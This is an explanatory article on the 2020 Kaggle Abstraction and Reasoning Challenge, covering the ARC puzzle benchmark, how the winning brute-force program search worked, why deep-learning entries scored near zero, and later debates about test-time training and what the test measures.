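# The 2020 Kaggle Abstraction and Reasoning Challenge: how program search beat deep learning

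## The test, the contest and the scores

The Abstraction and Reasoning Challenge ran on the data-science platform Kaggle from February to May 2020. Johan Sokrates Wind, competing as icecuber, won with a hand-built program that solved about a fifth of the 100 hidden visual puzzles. No entry that relied on deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data, solved more than 1% of them.

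The puzzles came from François Chollet, an AI researcher and the creator of the Keras deep-learning library. In November 2019 he published *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper that proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills, along with 1,000 puzzles to measure this. He called the collection the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. It is now called ARC-AGI-1 because it has had two successors.

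### The tasks

Each puzzle, or task, consists of a few example pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, and at least one test input, which is a grid without a partner. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to the test input to produce the missing output, including its height and width. Only an exact match counts, so an answer with even one wrong cell scores nothing.

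One of the easy tasks uses 9-by-9 grids. Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, say that every red cell gains yellow neighbours on its diagonals, and every blue cell gains orange neighbours above, below, left and right. The solver must infer this rule by comparing the example grids, then apply it to red and blue cells in new positions.

Other tasks have little in common with that one. In *Learning to Solve Abstract Reasoning Problems with Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Bednarek and Krawiec (2024) mention recolouring objects, mirroring part of a picture, counting, and a kind of intuitive physics in which the input shows moving objects at one moment and the output shows them at the next. Black is usually the background colour, but not in every task.

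Chollet wanted people and programs to start roughly level, so he kept language and facts about the world out of the tasks. The tasks rely instead on core knowledge, a small set of concepts that, according to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues, humans have from birth or acquire very early. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) list four parts of it: objects that persist and interact on contact; small numbers and comparisons of size; basic geometry such as lines, symmetry and containment; and agents that act towards goals. By their reading, Chollet built the tasks on only the first three. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, include the fourth and give the example of drawing the shortest path through a maze. These concepts are hard to turn into code. Moskvichev and colleagues point out that even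 deciding which cells make up one object can depend on the rest of the grid.

### The split, and how people do

Chollet published 800 of the 1,000 tasks, 400 for training and 400 harder ones for evaluation. He kept the other 200 hidden so that nobody could build a program around them. The Kaggle contest used half of the hidden tasks, according to the benchmark's information page *What is ARC?*. In 2024 the organisers formally divided the 200 into two sets of 100, one for contest entries that run offline and one for commercial models that need an internet connection.

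The best data on how hard the tasks are for people come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a study of 1,729 people recruited through an online marketplace for paid piecework. Most received five tasks each. Participants had three attempts per task and on average solved 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks. About ten people tried each task, and at least one of them succeeded on 790 of the 800 tasks. An earlier study of 40 training tasks had put human accuracy at 83.8%.

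Feedback raised these averages, because participants learned after each attempt whether it was right, while contest programs learned nothing between guesses. On the first attempt alone, the evaluation score was 47.8%. But the participants were crowd workers with little at stake, which pulled the averages down, and about a quarter of the evaluation group dropped out before finishing. LeGris and colleagues put the true evaluation average between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how the dropouts would have done. Motivated people can do much better. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' technical report on a later contest, lists two testers at 97% and 98%, though two people are a very small sample.

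Estimates of how long people need to solve a task differ by a factor of about ten. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an average of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task. The crowd workers took 4 minutes 19 seconds per attempt on training tasks and 6 minutes 39 seconds on evaluation tasks. Their times include colouring in the answer with an on-screen editor, which probably accounts for part of the gap, since evaluation outputs average 235 cells.

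### The contest

Kaggle opened the challenge in mid-February 2020 with $20,000 in prizes and a final submission date of 27 May, as TechTalks (2020) reported at the launch. The contest closed on 28 May. A second-place entrant later counted 914 participants, while the organisers' figure is 913 teams.

Entrants submitted code, and Kaggle ran it offline on 100 hidden tasks. For each test input, a program could propose three grids. A test input counted as solved if any of the three was right, and a task counted as solved if all its test inputs were.

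Kaggle contests usually show entrants a running score on one part of the hidden data and decide the ranking on another part. In this contest, all 100 hidden tasks fed the public leaderboard, which an entrant writing in Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark* called the contest's one major flaw. Teams could submit three times a day, according to *Formal Fields* (2020), a paper by another entrant. Over 104 days, each team could therefore get about 300 scores on the same tasks. Entrants would tend to keep an operation that raised the score and drop one that did not change it. Nobody could look at the hidden tasks, but *Formal Fields* describes them as "not really unseen" by the end. All of the 2020 scores thus reflect some fitting to these 100 tasks, and the amount cannot be determined from the published scores.

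### The scores

Wind's program solved 21 of the 100 tasks. Several accounts instead give 20.6%, which comes from the error rate of 0.794 that Bednarek and Krawiec report. A count over 100 tasks cannot produce that percentage. The leaderboard probably averaged over test inputs, since a few tasks have more than one, and 21 correct out of 102 gives an error rate of 0.794.

The second-place program solved 19% of the tasks. Moskvichev and colleagues report that its output combined with Wind's solved about 31%, which was still the best result on this set as of April 2023. If the two programs had solved entirely different tasks, the total would have been 40%. Assuming the combination kept everything that either program solved alone, both programs solved about nine of the same tasks, and each solved ten or more that the other missed. This overlap is surprisingly small for two programs that both searched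 through hand-written grid operations.

Scores dropped steeply below the top places. The Lamarr Institute, a German AI research centre, describes on its website a team that finished 28th with 3% of the tasks solved, so at most 27 of the more than 900 teams scored higher than that.

Together, the entries solved a much higher share of the hidden tasks, 49%, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the later contests. This figure counts every task that at least one team solved at some point. No single program scored 49%, and nobody could have assembled one that did without knowing afterwards which team was right on which task. The number of teams also raises the figure, because a task counts even if only one team out of 900 solved it once, with three guesses per test input. The figure measures how much of the test the methods in use that spring could solve between them.

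ARC Prize describes those methods as variants of brute-force program search. In program search, a computer tries combinations of ready-made operations, such as rotating the grid, picking out the largest object or changing a colour, until one combination turns every example input into its output. The search is brute-force when nothing learned from data guides what to try next.

Chollet had expected program search to do best, but not to score this high. At the launch he wrote that the test was "partially approachable today using program synthesis", another name for the same family of methods, and that a capable and motivated person could reach 5–10% of the hidden tasks within a few weeks. The entrant who wrote for Weights & Biases remembers the organisers being confident that nobody would get past 20%. Wind's 21% was at least double Chollet's forecast, although Wind had three months rather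 than a few weeks.

### Deep learning and the size of the answer

*ARC Prize 2024* reports that no deep-learning entry scored above 1%, or one task, on the 100-task test. Larger scale did not help at first either. GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released later in 2020, scored 0% on the public evaluation tasks under direct prompting, in which the model receives the example grids as text and has to generate the missing output.

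The tasks are difficult partly because there are so many possible answers. Most of deep learning's well-known successes up to then had involved choosing an answer from a fixed list, such as the name of the animal in a photograph. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee calculate that a full 30 by 30 grid, with 900 cells and ten possible colours for each, can be filled in 10^900 ways. Only one of them earns credit, so having three guesses barely improves the odds of finding it by chance.

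The figure is somewhat unfair to neural networks, since no sensible predictor picks at random among all possible fillings. Most outputs are smaller than 30 by 30, and many repeat large parts of the input. But the exact-match rule is severe even for a predictor that gets nearly every cell right. A network that colours each cell correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would correctly fill an average-sized evaluation output of 235 cells about 9% of the time, and a full 30 by 30 grid about once in 8,500 attempts.

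A network that Bednarek and Krawiec trained several years later showed the same effect in practice. It only had to compress a grid and then reproduce it, with no rule to discover. On unfamiliar grids, it got 99.98% of cells right but only 96.36% of whole grids, so nearly one grid in 27 contained an error.

The other difficulty is the shortage of examples. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights over a large number of cases, and each ARC-AGI-1 task offers about three. The 800 public tasks together contain a few thousand pairs, but they follow hundreds of different rules. Chollet designed the hidden tasks to follow yet other rules, though *What is ARC?* names one type of task that recurred, filling in the empty patch of a patterned grid. A network could learn from the public tasks what ARC grids tend to look like, but it still had only about three pairs from which to learn a new task's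 rule. The Lamarr Institute also mentions that many machine-learning methods expect inputs and outputs of fixed size, while ARC grid sizes can change within a single task.

Golubev and colleagues still learned from data, but they used decision trees, a much older form of machine learning in which the computer learns a sequence of simple yes-or-no tests. According to Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, the method handled tasks in which the output is a rectangle cut out of the input. It computed features of the grids, trained a new tree on each task's examples, and used that tree to predict the rectangle's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height in the test input.

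The four numbers that define a rectangle are far easier to learn from three examples than the contents of 900 cells. A 30 by 30 grid contains 216,225 possible rectangles but can be filled in 10^900 ways, and once the program has chosen the right rectangle, every cell inside it is correct. The approach solved 7% of the hidden tasks, which is a third of Wind's score and at least seven times that of any deep-learning entry. The trees were useless on tasks that required anything other than cropping, because a person had decided in advance what form the answer would take.

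## How the winning program worked

Wind wrote a brute-force program search in C++. Like Golubev's program, it relied on choices a person made in advance, but it could combine the grid operations in its hand-written library in about 400 million ways.

### Pieces and chains

Bober-Irizar and Banerjee describe two steps that prepare for the search. The program normalises the colours by renaming them so that tasks that differ only in colour look alike. This helps because some operations use one fixed colour. For example, an operation that always fills closed shapes with blue is useless for a task that needs green unless the program swaps the two colours first. The program also estimates the height and width of the missing output. If every example output is the same size as its input, the test output probably is too.

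The library has 42 functions. A typical one transforms one grid into another, for instance by rotating it, erasing a colour or filling in the interior of objects. Many functions come in several versions, which brings the total to 142. The function that erases a colour, for example, has ten versions, one per colour.

The program applies each variant to all the inputs of a task at once, including the test inputs. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee call the resulting set of grids a piece. The search starts with a piece that holds the original inputs. Applying the 142 variants to it gives up to 142 new pieces. The program then applies the variants to those pieces and repeats the process, stopping after four steps.

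The program stores the pieces in a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by one-way links that never lead back to the start. Each link runs from a piece to the result of applying a function to it. Different chains of functions often produce identical grids, and the program keeps only one copy. For example, rotating a piece by 180 degrees twice restores the original, so the program stores nothing new and does not search any further from there.

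Once the graph is complete, the program compares each piece with the example outputs. If all its example grids match, the chain of functions that produced it is a candidate solution. The piece already contains the answer for the test input, because the program applied every function in the chain to that input too.

Several chains may fit the examples but produce different outputs for the test input. If grey is the rarest colour in every example, "erase grey" and "erase the rarest colour" both fit, but they give different answers when the rarest colour in the test input is red. The program ranks its candidates by a rough measure of complexity, on the assumption that a simpler rule is more likely to be intended, and submits the top three.

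### Two small tasks

A made-up task shows the procedure. R, B and G stand for red, blue and grey, and dots are black cells.

```
 Example 1             Example 2             Test

 R . G      . . R      G B .      . B .      . R R
 R . .  ->  . . R      . . R  ->  R . .      G . .  ->  ?
 . B .      . B .      . . R      R . .      B . G
```

In this task, each output is the input grid with its grey cells erased and everything else mirrored left to right. The program starts with one piece, made up of the three input grids. Erasing grey gives a new piece and mirroring gives another, but neither matches the example outputs. Erasing green changes nothing because no grid contains green, so the program merges that result with the starting piece.

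At the second step, the program mirrors the piece without grey, and both example grids match the expected outputs. Mirroring first and then erasing grey produces the same grids, so the graph stores them only once. The third grid in the piece is the answer to the test, with two red cells at the left of the top row, an empty middle row, and a blue cell in the bottom right corner.

A small change to the rule defeats this method. In the next task the red cells switch sides but the blue ones stay put.

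```
 Example 1             Example 2             Test

 R . .      . . R      . . R      R . .      R R .
 R . .  ->  . . R      R . .  ->  . . R      . . .  ->  ?
 B . .      B . .      . . B      . . B      . . B
```

Mirroring moves the whole grid, blue cells included. Removing the blue cells first avoids this, but later functions can't restore them because each function receives only the grid that the previous one produced. No chain of erasing and mirroring therefore gives the right output.

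For such cases Wind added what Bober-Irizar and Banerjee call the greedy stacker. It picks a random subset of the examples and looks for the piece that best matches their outputs. It then lays more pieces on top, treating their empty cells as transparent, and each time chooses the piece that best accounts for the cells still unexplained. It is "greedy" because it makes each choice without planning ahead. It tries to minimise the Hamming distance, the number of cells in which two grids differ.

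In the second task, the piece made by erasing blue and then mirroring matches 16 of the 18 example cells. The other two cells should be blue, and another piece, made by erasing red, has blue in exactly those places. Laying it over the first piece completes both examples. The same overlay on the test grids gives two red cells at the right of the top row and a blue cell in the bottom right corner.

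### The size of the search

Four steps with 142 choices each give 142^4 = 406,586,896 chains. The graph holds at most about 10 million pieces, so at least 39 out of 40 of these chains add nothing to it. Many duplicates come from functions that have no effect. If a task uses only four of the ten colours, six of the ten erasing variants leave every grid unchanged. Merging early duplicates saves the most work. When a two-step chain produces a piece already in the graph, the program skips the 142^2 = 20,164 ways of continuing that chain for two more steps.

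The search usually generates far fewer candidates than the maximum. In *A Divide, Align & Conquer Strategy For Program Synthesis* (2023), Witt, Dumančić and colleagues ran Wind's program on the 400 public training tasks with chains of up to four functions. It generated about 1.3 million candidates per task, in 35 seconds on average.

This is only feasible because the functions take one input, so each further step multiplies the number of chains by 142. A function that combined two grids could take any pair of pieces. After one step there are up to 143 pieces, counting the starting one, which form 20,449 ordered pairs. If every pair gave a new piece, the next round would have 418 million pairs and the one after that about 10^17. The greedy stacker gets some of the benefit of combining grids with much less computation, because it only starts once the graph is finished and chooses pieces by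 what the output still lacks.

Long programs take too long to find, even with one-input functions. Witt and colleagues give the example of a task whose solution swaps colours eight times. An eight-step search has 142^8 chains, or about 10^17. Merging would remove most of them, but too many would remain. The search had 1.3 million candidates at four steps, which means the number grew by a factor of about 34 per step. If that factor held, eight steps would produce 1.7 trillion candidates, and one task would take about 17 months at the speed Witt and colleagues measured.

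Their own program, BEN, solves the task quickly by dividing the grids into objects, pairing each input object with an output object, and searching for a short program for each pair. The eight colour swaps then take eight one-step searches.

### What Wind put in by hand

Most of the program's information about grids is built into its functions, which Wind designed by solving tasks by hand. Xu, Khalil and Sanner (2022), in *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, report that Wind first solved 200 tasks this way. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee mention only 100, all from the harder public evaluation set. The two accounts agree if the other 100 were training tasks. *Formal Fields* adds that Wind also tried to guess which ideas the hidden tasks might contain and wrote functions for those.

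Some of the functions are quite specialised. Witt and colleagues found one that simulates gravity, so that objects drop to the bottom of the grid, and one that finds a shortest path. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee gave finding the shortest way through a maze as an example of core knowledge about goals. Wind's program already has a function for this, so the search only has to find that it fits the task.

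Other functions are shortcuts. For example, cutPickMax cuts a grid into parts and keeps the one that ranks highest on some measure. The library also has a separate function for each of these operations, but combining them uses one of the four steps instead of two, so the search can find some programs that would otherwise need five steps.

Witt and colleagues also measured how much the choice of functions matters by cutting Wind's library from 42 functions to the 30 that roughly corresponded to what BEN could do. With the same search method, the share of training tasks solved fell from 47% to less than 25%. Wind could study these public tasks while writing the functions, so the 12 removed functions may have mattered less on the hidden tasks.

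The hand-solved tasks may also explain why Wind's program scored higher on the public evaluation tasks than on the hidden ones. In Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's tests, it solved 160 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, or 40%, compared with about 21% of the hidden tasks. If it solved all 100 of the evaluation tasks that Wind had worked through, it solved only 60 of the other 300, or 20%, which is almost exactly its hidden score. If it solved 80 of the 100, it solved 27% of the others, and part of the gap needs another explanation, such as harder hidden tasks. In either case, the hidden score better indicates how the program does on tasks its author has not seen.

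The second-place program had the same basic design, with 50 hand-written operations. It used a genetic algorithm to search for chains. The algorithm keeps a pool of candidates, makes random changes to the better ones and repeats this over many rounds. It can reach longer chains without first trying every short one, but it can miss a short solution that an exhaustive search would find. Both programs also created extra versions of the examples, for instance by flipping the grids along the diagonal.

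### Tests against people and other systems, 2022–2024

Over the next few years, researchers used Wind's program as a baseline. Newer models have since far exceeded all of these scores, but the tests are still useful for seeing what the program could and could not do.

Moskvichev and colleagues built ConceptARC in 2023 to test whether a system that solves one task about a concept can also solve others about the same concept. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with ten new tasks for each and three test inputs per task, for a total of 480 test inputs. The tasks are deliberately easier than Chollet's. Neither Wind nor the second-place team could have fitted a program to them, because they did not exist in 2020.

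Wind's program averaged about 51% across the concepts and the second-place program about 28%. Their contest scores were much closer, at 21% and 19%. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, averaged about 19% when given the grids as rows of numbers. The 415 people in the study averaged about 91%. The human average excludes 67 people who failed very simple tasks or gave nonsensical explanations. Excluding them was reasonable, because pretending to fail was the fastest way to finish the study, but it raises the average. The winning program's score may also be slightly too high, because in a few tasks the right answer was a copy of the input.

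The program's accuracy varied widely between types of task. It did best on extending lines or shapes to a boundary, where it scored 77% and people scored 93%. It did worst on copying, where it scored 23% and people scored 94%. Copying an object into a marked place requires keeping track of both the object and the place, and functions that process one grid at a time are probably poorly suited to that.

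One copying task required putting a copy of a red and green object inside a blue rectangle. One participant made the copy correctly but deleted the original. Moskvichev and colleagues call this a near miss because the person had clearly understood the idea, whereas they could find no notion of copying in the program's answer. They reached the same conclusion about a task on extending a line, even though the program did best on that concept. The program could apparently solve most tasks of a kind and still be far off on the next one, depending on whether some chain of functions happened to fit.

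Xu and colleagues compared Wind's program with their own, ARGA, on 160 public tasks about objects. ARGA first turns a grid into a graph whose points are objects, so it can move or recolour a whole object in one operation. It then extends whichever partial program has come closest to the example outputs. It also rules out operations that contradict the examples. For example, if no object changes position in any of them, ARGA does not try moving one.

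On the 31 tasks about moving objects, ARGA explored about 3,800 states on average before it found a solution, and Wind's program about 2.2 million. ARGA solved 17 of these tasks and Wind's program 15. On all 160 tasks, Wind's program solved 64 and ARGA 57. The programs differ less in effort than in states explored, because Wind's program builds its whole graph before it checks for a solution, even when a single function would solve the task. Wind's program was faster on the movement tasks, taking 62 seconds to ARGA's 90, which Xu and colleagues attribute partly to its being written in C++, which is faster than ARGA's Python.

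In the same experiment, Wind's program sometimes found a rule that fitted all the examples but failed the test. It reproduced every example output on 79 tasks but got only 64 test outputs right. The number of false rules is higher than the difference of 15, because on recolouring tasks the program got 28 test outputs right but fitted all the examples on only 23 tasks. This may be because the greedy stacker can work from a subset of the examples. On the other two kinds of task, at least 20 rules fitted all the examples and failed the test. However, Xu and colleagues counted only the top-ranked answer, and a second or third guess in the contest might have solved some of these tasks.

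In 2024 Bober-Irizar and Banerjee ran several systems on all 800 public tasks, with three guesses per test input. One was their own version of DreamCoder, a program search that uses a neural network to pick what to try first.

| System | Training tasks solved (of 400) | Evaluation tasks solved (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| Wind's program | 209 | 160 |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 32 |
| DreamCoder | 70 | 18 |
| ARGA | 49 | 10 |

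Most systems solved two to four times as many training tasks as evaluation tasks, while Wind's program solved only 1.3 times as many. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee suspect that the hand-solved evaluation tasks partly explain this. If so, the program's lead on the evaluation set comes partly from preparation, but it also solved more than twice as many training tasks as GPT-4.

DreamCoder lost despite having 77 functions, some of them adapted from Wind's, and trying about 3.9 million programs per task. Its neural network nearly doubled the number of training tasks it solved in a given time. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee propose adding the features of Wind's program that DreamCoder lacked, such as colour normalisation and especially the greedy stacker. DreamCoder gave no credit for a mostly correct output, but the stacker could use one as a layer of the answer.

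## Three readings of the result

The 2020 scores are not in dispute, but people have drawn three conclusions from them. Chollet saw evidence of a limit in deep learning. Some entrants, including Wind, thought the winning programs had little to do with intelligence. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, argued that neural networks can solve such tasks if they keep learning while working on them.

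### A limit of deep learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defines skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill at tasks nobody prepared it for. In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (2024), Mike Knoop and Chollet, who founded ARC Prize together, compare skill to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new ones.

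Chollet's paper also gives a formal definition. It uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Without its weighting terms, the definition comes to this, averaged over a range of tasks:

intelligence ≈ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system already has that helps with the task, and experience is what it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the training examples leave open. Nobody can calculate the result exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program.

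The Kaggle leaderboard gave Wind's program full credit for every solved task, with no adjustment for the knowledge built into it. Wind had written the program's functions after solving at least 100 tasks by hand. Chollet's definition of intelligence would count those functions as priors, so a program could score 21% and have very little intelligence in his sense.

Chollet's argument against neural networks starts from the idea that a trained network treats a new input much like similar inputs in its training data. This works when the data includes many examples close to the new input. Weights & Biases quotes him describing deep learning as "conceptually similar to a locality-sensitive hashtable", a lookup table that stores similar items together. Each ARC-AGI-1 task has its own rule, so the closest rule from training is usually the wrong one.

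Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, rejects the idea that networks interpolate, or fill in the gaps between known examples. An image with a thousand pixels is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where a new point almost never lies between the old ones. Chollet's defenders answer that the pixels of real images depend on one another, so the images lie close to a much simpler surface within that space, on which interpolation is possible. Researchers still argue about this. The practical claim, that networks do badly on rules unlike those in their training data, could be true even if LeCun is right about the geometry.

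By 2024 Chollet had extended the argument to large language models. In his view, they store many small programs and retrieve the one that best fits the prompt. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Language models could decode shifts that are common online but failed on unusual ones. He called this an intrinsic limitation of "all deep learning". That claim is hard to reconcile with later results. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best language-model systems scored above 96% on ARC-AGI-1. A narrower claim, about the networks of 2020 used in the ordinary way, fits the contest well.

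Chollet did not think brute force was the way forward either, although he had recommended program search to the entrants and predicted that it would win. Program search needs only a few examples, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, as it did in Wind's search, a problem known as combinatorial explosion. Knoop and Chollet point out that a person solving one of these tasks sees a couple of possible rules and checks them, rather than testing millions.

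In November 2020, at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Chollet proposed that neural networks should guide the search. He later explained the idea using chess. A player calculates only a few lines move by move, having already ruled out the rest by intuition. A network could supply the intuition by suggesting which operations to try. It could also handle perception by dividing the grid into objects for the search to work on.

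If a network cut Wind's 142 choices at each step to the ten most promising, an eight-step search would have 10^8 chains, about a quarter as many as Wind's four-step search. But the right operation would have to be among the ten at every step. If the chance of that were 90% at each step, and errors were independent, the network would keep all eight right operations only 43% of the time.

For several years, little evidence supported the proposal. DreamCoder, which used a network in roughly this way, solved far fewer tasks than Wind's program in Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's tests. At the end of 2024, *ARC Prize 2024* still reported that searches guided by deep learning had no decisive advantage over brute force using a similar amount of computation.

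In the same report, the organisers made a much larger claim, that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) "had stalled" between 2020 and early 2024. The record on the hidden tasks rose only from about 20% to 33% in that time. The organisers wrote that AI systems had grown and memorised more data but had not become more general.

The record is poor evidence for this. Program search held the record for most of the period, so it mainly reflected how fast people improved their hand-written operations. The 33% came from MindsAI, the team of Cole and Osman, which had started training networks at test time in 2023. Also, few people were working on the benchmark. Knoop had asked AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area about it for several years, and fewer than 10% had heard of it. After ARC Prize offered $600,000 for a score of 85%, the record rose to 55.5% in five months.

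The language models' scores support the organisers better. Under direct prompting, GPT-3 solved none of the public evaluation tasks in 2020 and GPT-4o solved 9% in 2024, a small gain for four years of rapid growth in size and training data. But this shows a stall in general intelligence only if ARC-AGI-1 measures general intelligence, which the contest's critics doubt.

### A victory for hand-written operations

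Wind was one of the first to play down the result. Moskvichev and colleagues quote Wind as saying "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI". Alejandro de Miquel Bleier, from the second-place team, wrote that none of the participants had found "a satisfying, AI-focused solution". Neither had any obvious reason to belittle their own work, but these remarks state conclusions without arguing for them.

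Moskvichev and colleagues argue that because the tasks are so open-ended, even a much larger set of grid operations would not bring this kind of search near human performance. The entrant who wrote for Weights & Biases had the same worry about the task in which red cells gain yellow neighbours and blue cells gain orange ones. A person makes up those two operations on the spot, but a program like Wind's needs them, or the parts to build them from, in its domain-specific language (DSL), the set of operations it searches through. Adding an operation for every such case would eventually turn the DSL into a general programming language, with far too many programs to search.

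The doubt has held up fairly well. The best single brute-force entry, by Agnis Liukis, solved 40% of the hidden tasks in 2024. That is nearly twice Wind's score, with one fewer guess per test input, but well below the 97% and 98% that the organisers' two human testers scored.

Most of the leading teams had also independently written much the same operations, which cut out parts of the grid, recoloured them, checked for symmetry, and moved or copied objects. This could mean that a small stock of ideas underlies the tasks, as Chollet intended, or equally that everyone had studied the same 800 public tasks. The Weights & Biases entrant compared the work to feature engineering, in which people decide by hand what a learning program should look at, and saw a lot of good engineering in the top entries but no major new idea.

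The contest's scoring adds to the doubt, because teams could tune their programs to the running scores on the hidden tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* acknowledges the problem and estimates that entrants received about 10,000 scores on these tasks over four contests. To address this, the organisers used one set of tasks for running scores and another for the final ranking.

Fitting probably had a modest effect on the score of Wind's program, because the program did no better on the hidden tasks than it seems to have done on the public evaluation tasks Wind had not worked through. This comparison is not conclusive, because if the hidden tasks are harder, some fitting could have made up the difference.

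Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the hidden tasks by some form of brute-force search. The organisers' later paper, *ARC Prize 2024*, takes this to suggest that a large part of ARC-AGI-1 "does not carry a useful signal towards AGI". It also describes pooling the entries as a simple strategy that could have reached that score with relatively little computing.

That description is too generous, because a combined program would still have had to choose three guesses from the whole pool. A vote among the entries would pick the most common answers, so it could easily miss a task that only one team had solved. Running every entry would also take hundreds of times as much computation as running one. The two best programs together solved about 31 tasks, and it took all the other teams, more than 900, to add the last 18.

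Some of the 49 tasks may also have been solved by luck, because a program can produce the right grid using the wrong rule. Wind's program may have done this on a few of Xu and colleagues' recolouring tasks.

Liukis's 40% is better evidence than the pooled figure because a single program achieved it under contest rules. It supports the organisers' main point that brute force can solve a large share of the hidden tasks, although by 2024 entrants had been receiving scores on those tasks for four years.

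These tasks may still reveal something about neural networks. Solving a task that needs only a short chain of simple operations is weak evidence of intelligence, but failing it still needs an explanation. Deep-learning entries solved at most one hidden task in 2020, even though some of the hidden tasks turned out to be solvable by brute force. The test's flaws therefore reduce the significance of Wind's success more than that of the networks' failure.

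### Networks that stopped learning too soon

Cole and Osman attribute that failure to using the neural network without its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts its weights. Deep learning, they point out, consists of both, and abstractions form during training, when both are running. People usually then freeze the weights before giving the network new problems. An ARC task requires a new abstraction, but the optimiser needed to form one is no longer running. They propose test-time training, in which the optimiser continues to adjust the weights on each new task's examples.

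They illustrate the need for this with a task whose answer is the colour of the one line that does not cross any other. A solver may decide too early that the thinnest line matters, because the first few examples happen to fit. It then processes the grids for thickness and loses the information about crossings. Further processing of what it kept will not help, so it has to look at the grids again. Adjusting the weights lets the network do this.

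They also think some earlier networks had the wrong design. A common method for learning from few examples turns each example into a list of numbers and averages the lists. This can work for classifying images, where features learned in advance are often enough. It works poorly for finding a rule that mirrors red objects horizontally and blue ones vertically, because averaging can blur the details that separate the two cases. Cole and Osman instead give the network all the examples at once, as one long text, so it can compare any cell with any other.

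This stems from a disagreement about what kind of puzzle ARC is. Cole and Osman call the tasks "perceptual", because the hard part is seeing the grid in the right way, and deep learning is best at perception. Knoop and Chollet describe ARC as a programming benchmark and call it a misconception to treat it as a visual one. The same task can be both a perception problem and a programming problem. In the example with the lines, a program that picks the line without crossings is short once someone has thought of crossings.

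The best evidence for the case is Cole and Osman's comparison of the same trained network with and without test-time training, which raised its score on the hidden tasks from 13% to 39%. But they also found that extensive earlier training on ARC-like tasks was indispensable. They generated some of those tasks with a DSL inspired partly by the hand-written one in Wind's program, which their network later beat. They trained the network to identify the operations as well as produce the answers.

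A follower of Chollet could say that this training moved the human knowledge from the code into the data. Cole and Osman reply that it teaches general habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a rule against every example, and does not just leak solutions. Program search needs those habits too, and its programmer supplies them. This is a fair answer to the charge that only networks need so much help, but it does not show that their network learned efficiently in Chollet's sense, since all that training counts as priors or experience.

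The top deep-learning score of 1% in 2020 does not show how many participants seriously tried neural networks. According to Weights & Biases, participants discussed vision models and sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one string of symbols into another, but no method worked without hand-coded knowledge. Chollet had recommended a domain-specific language (DSL), and most people followed his advice. Some ruled out deep networks from the start. In assemblies' *Solving a Kaggle competition*, a programmer explains choosing a simpler network of associations because deep ones fail to generalise from so few examples.

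The Weights & Biases entrant tried something close to Chollet's later proposal. The entrant labelled the training tasks with 13 concepts, such as counting, symmetry and movement, and trained a network to recognise them so that a search could skip irrelevant operations. The network was surprisingly accurate on most of the concepts, though the dataset was tiny. The pandemic cut the work short before the entrant could test whether the network improved the search.

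Entrants also lacked much of what Cole and Osman used. GPT-3 came out after the contest, and entrants' programs ran offline, so they couldn't have called an online model anyway. Cole and Osman adapted LongT5, a language model that dates from 2021. The large collections of artificial ARC tasks, including one of 400,000, came later still. Entrants in 2020 had 800 public tasks and three months. The idea of test-time training had already been published by 2020, but entrants would have had much less to build on.

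More data and computing did not solve the problem by themselves, however. GPT-4 had far more of both than any entrant in 2020, but it solved only 32 of the 400 public evaluation tasks in Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's tests. The shortage of data and computing in 2020 explains why nobody built Cole and Osman's system then, but it doesn't explain why much larger networks with frozen weights kept doing badly for years.

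### Where the readings part

**Networks or frozen weights.** Chollet changed his position on this point. In October 2024 he said the limit applied to all deep learning. Weeks later, *ARC Prize 2024*, of which he is the lead author, attributed it to using "a frozen version of the model" and predicted that test-time training would become the main way for language models to handle unfamiliar tasks. That is close to Cole and Osman's view. Both positions would be hard to defend if a network with fixed weights could solve new tasks of this kind without any search.

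**The need for program search.** Knoop and Chollet argue that exact, step-by-step reasoning requires a search over programs made of discrete operations. Cole and Osman answer that people find it easier to solve a puzzle than to write a program that solves every version of it. In their early trials, a network did better when it produced the grid directly than when it wrote code. Code still has one great advantage, since the solver can run it on the examples to see whether it works.

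The dispute partly depends on what counts as search. *ARC Prize 2024* compares test-time training to program search because both recombine existing building blocks to fit a task. If search is defined that broadly, it includes almost any method that adapts to a task, and the claim that search is indispensable is nearly impossible to disprove. The claim is testable if "program" means an explicit list of steps that a computer can run and check.

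**What the test measures.** *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is sympathetic to Chollet's definition but doubts that intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for only one class of puzzle. Moskvichev and colleagues point out that a program that solves one counting task may have used a trick unrelated to counting, so ConceptARC tests each concept with several tasks.

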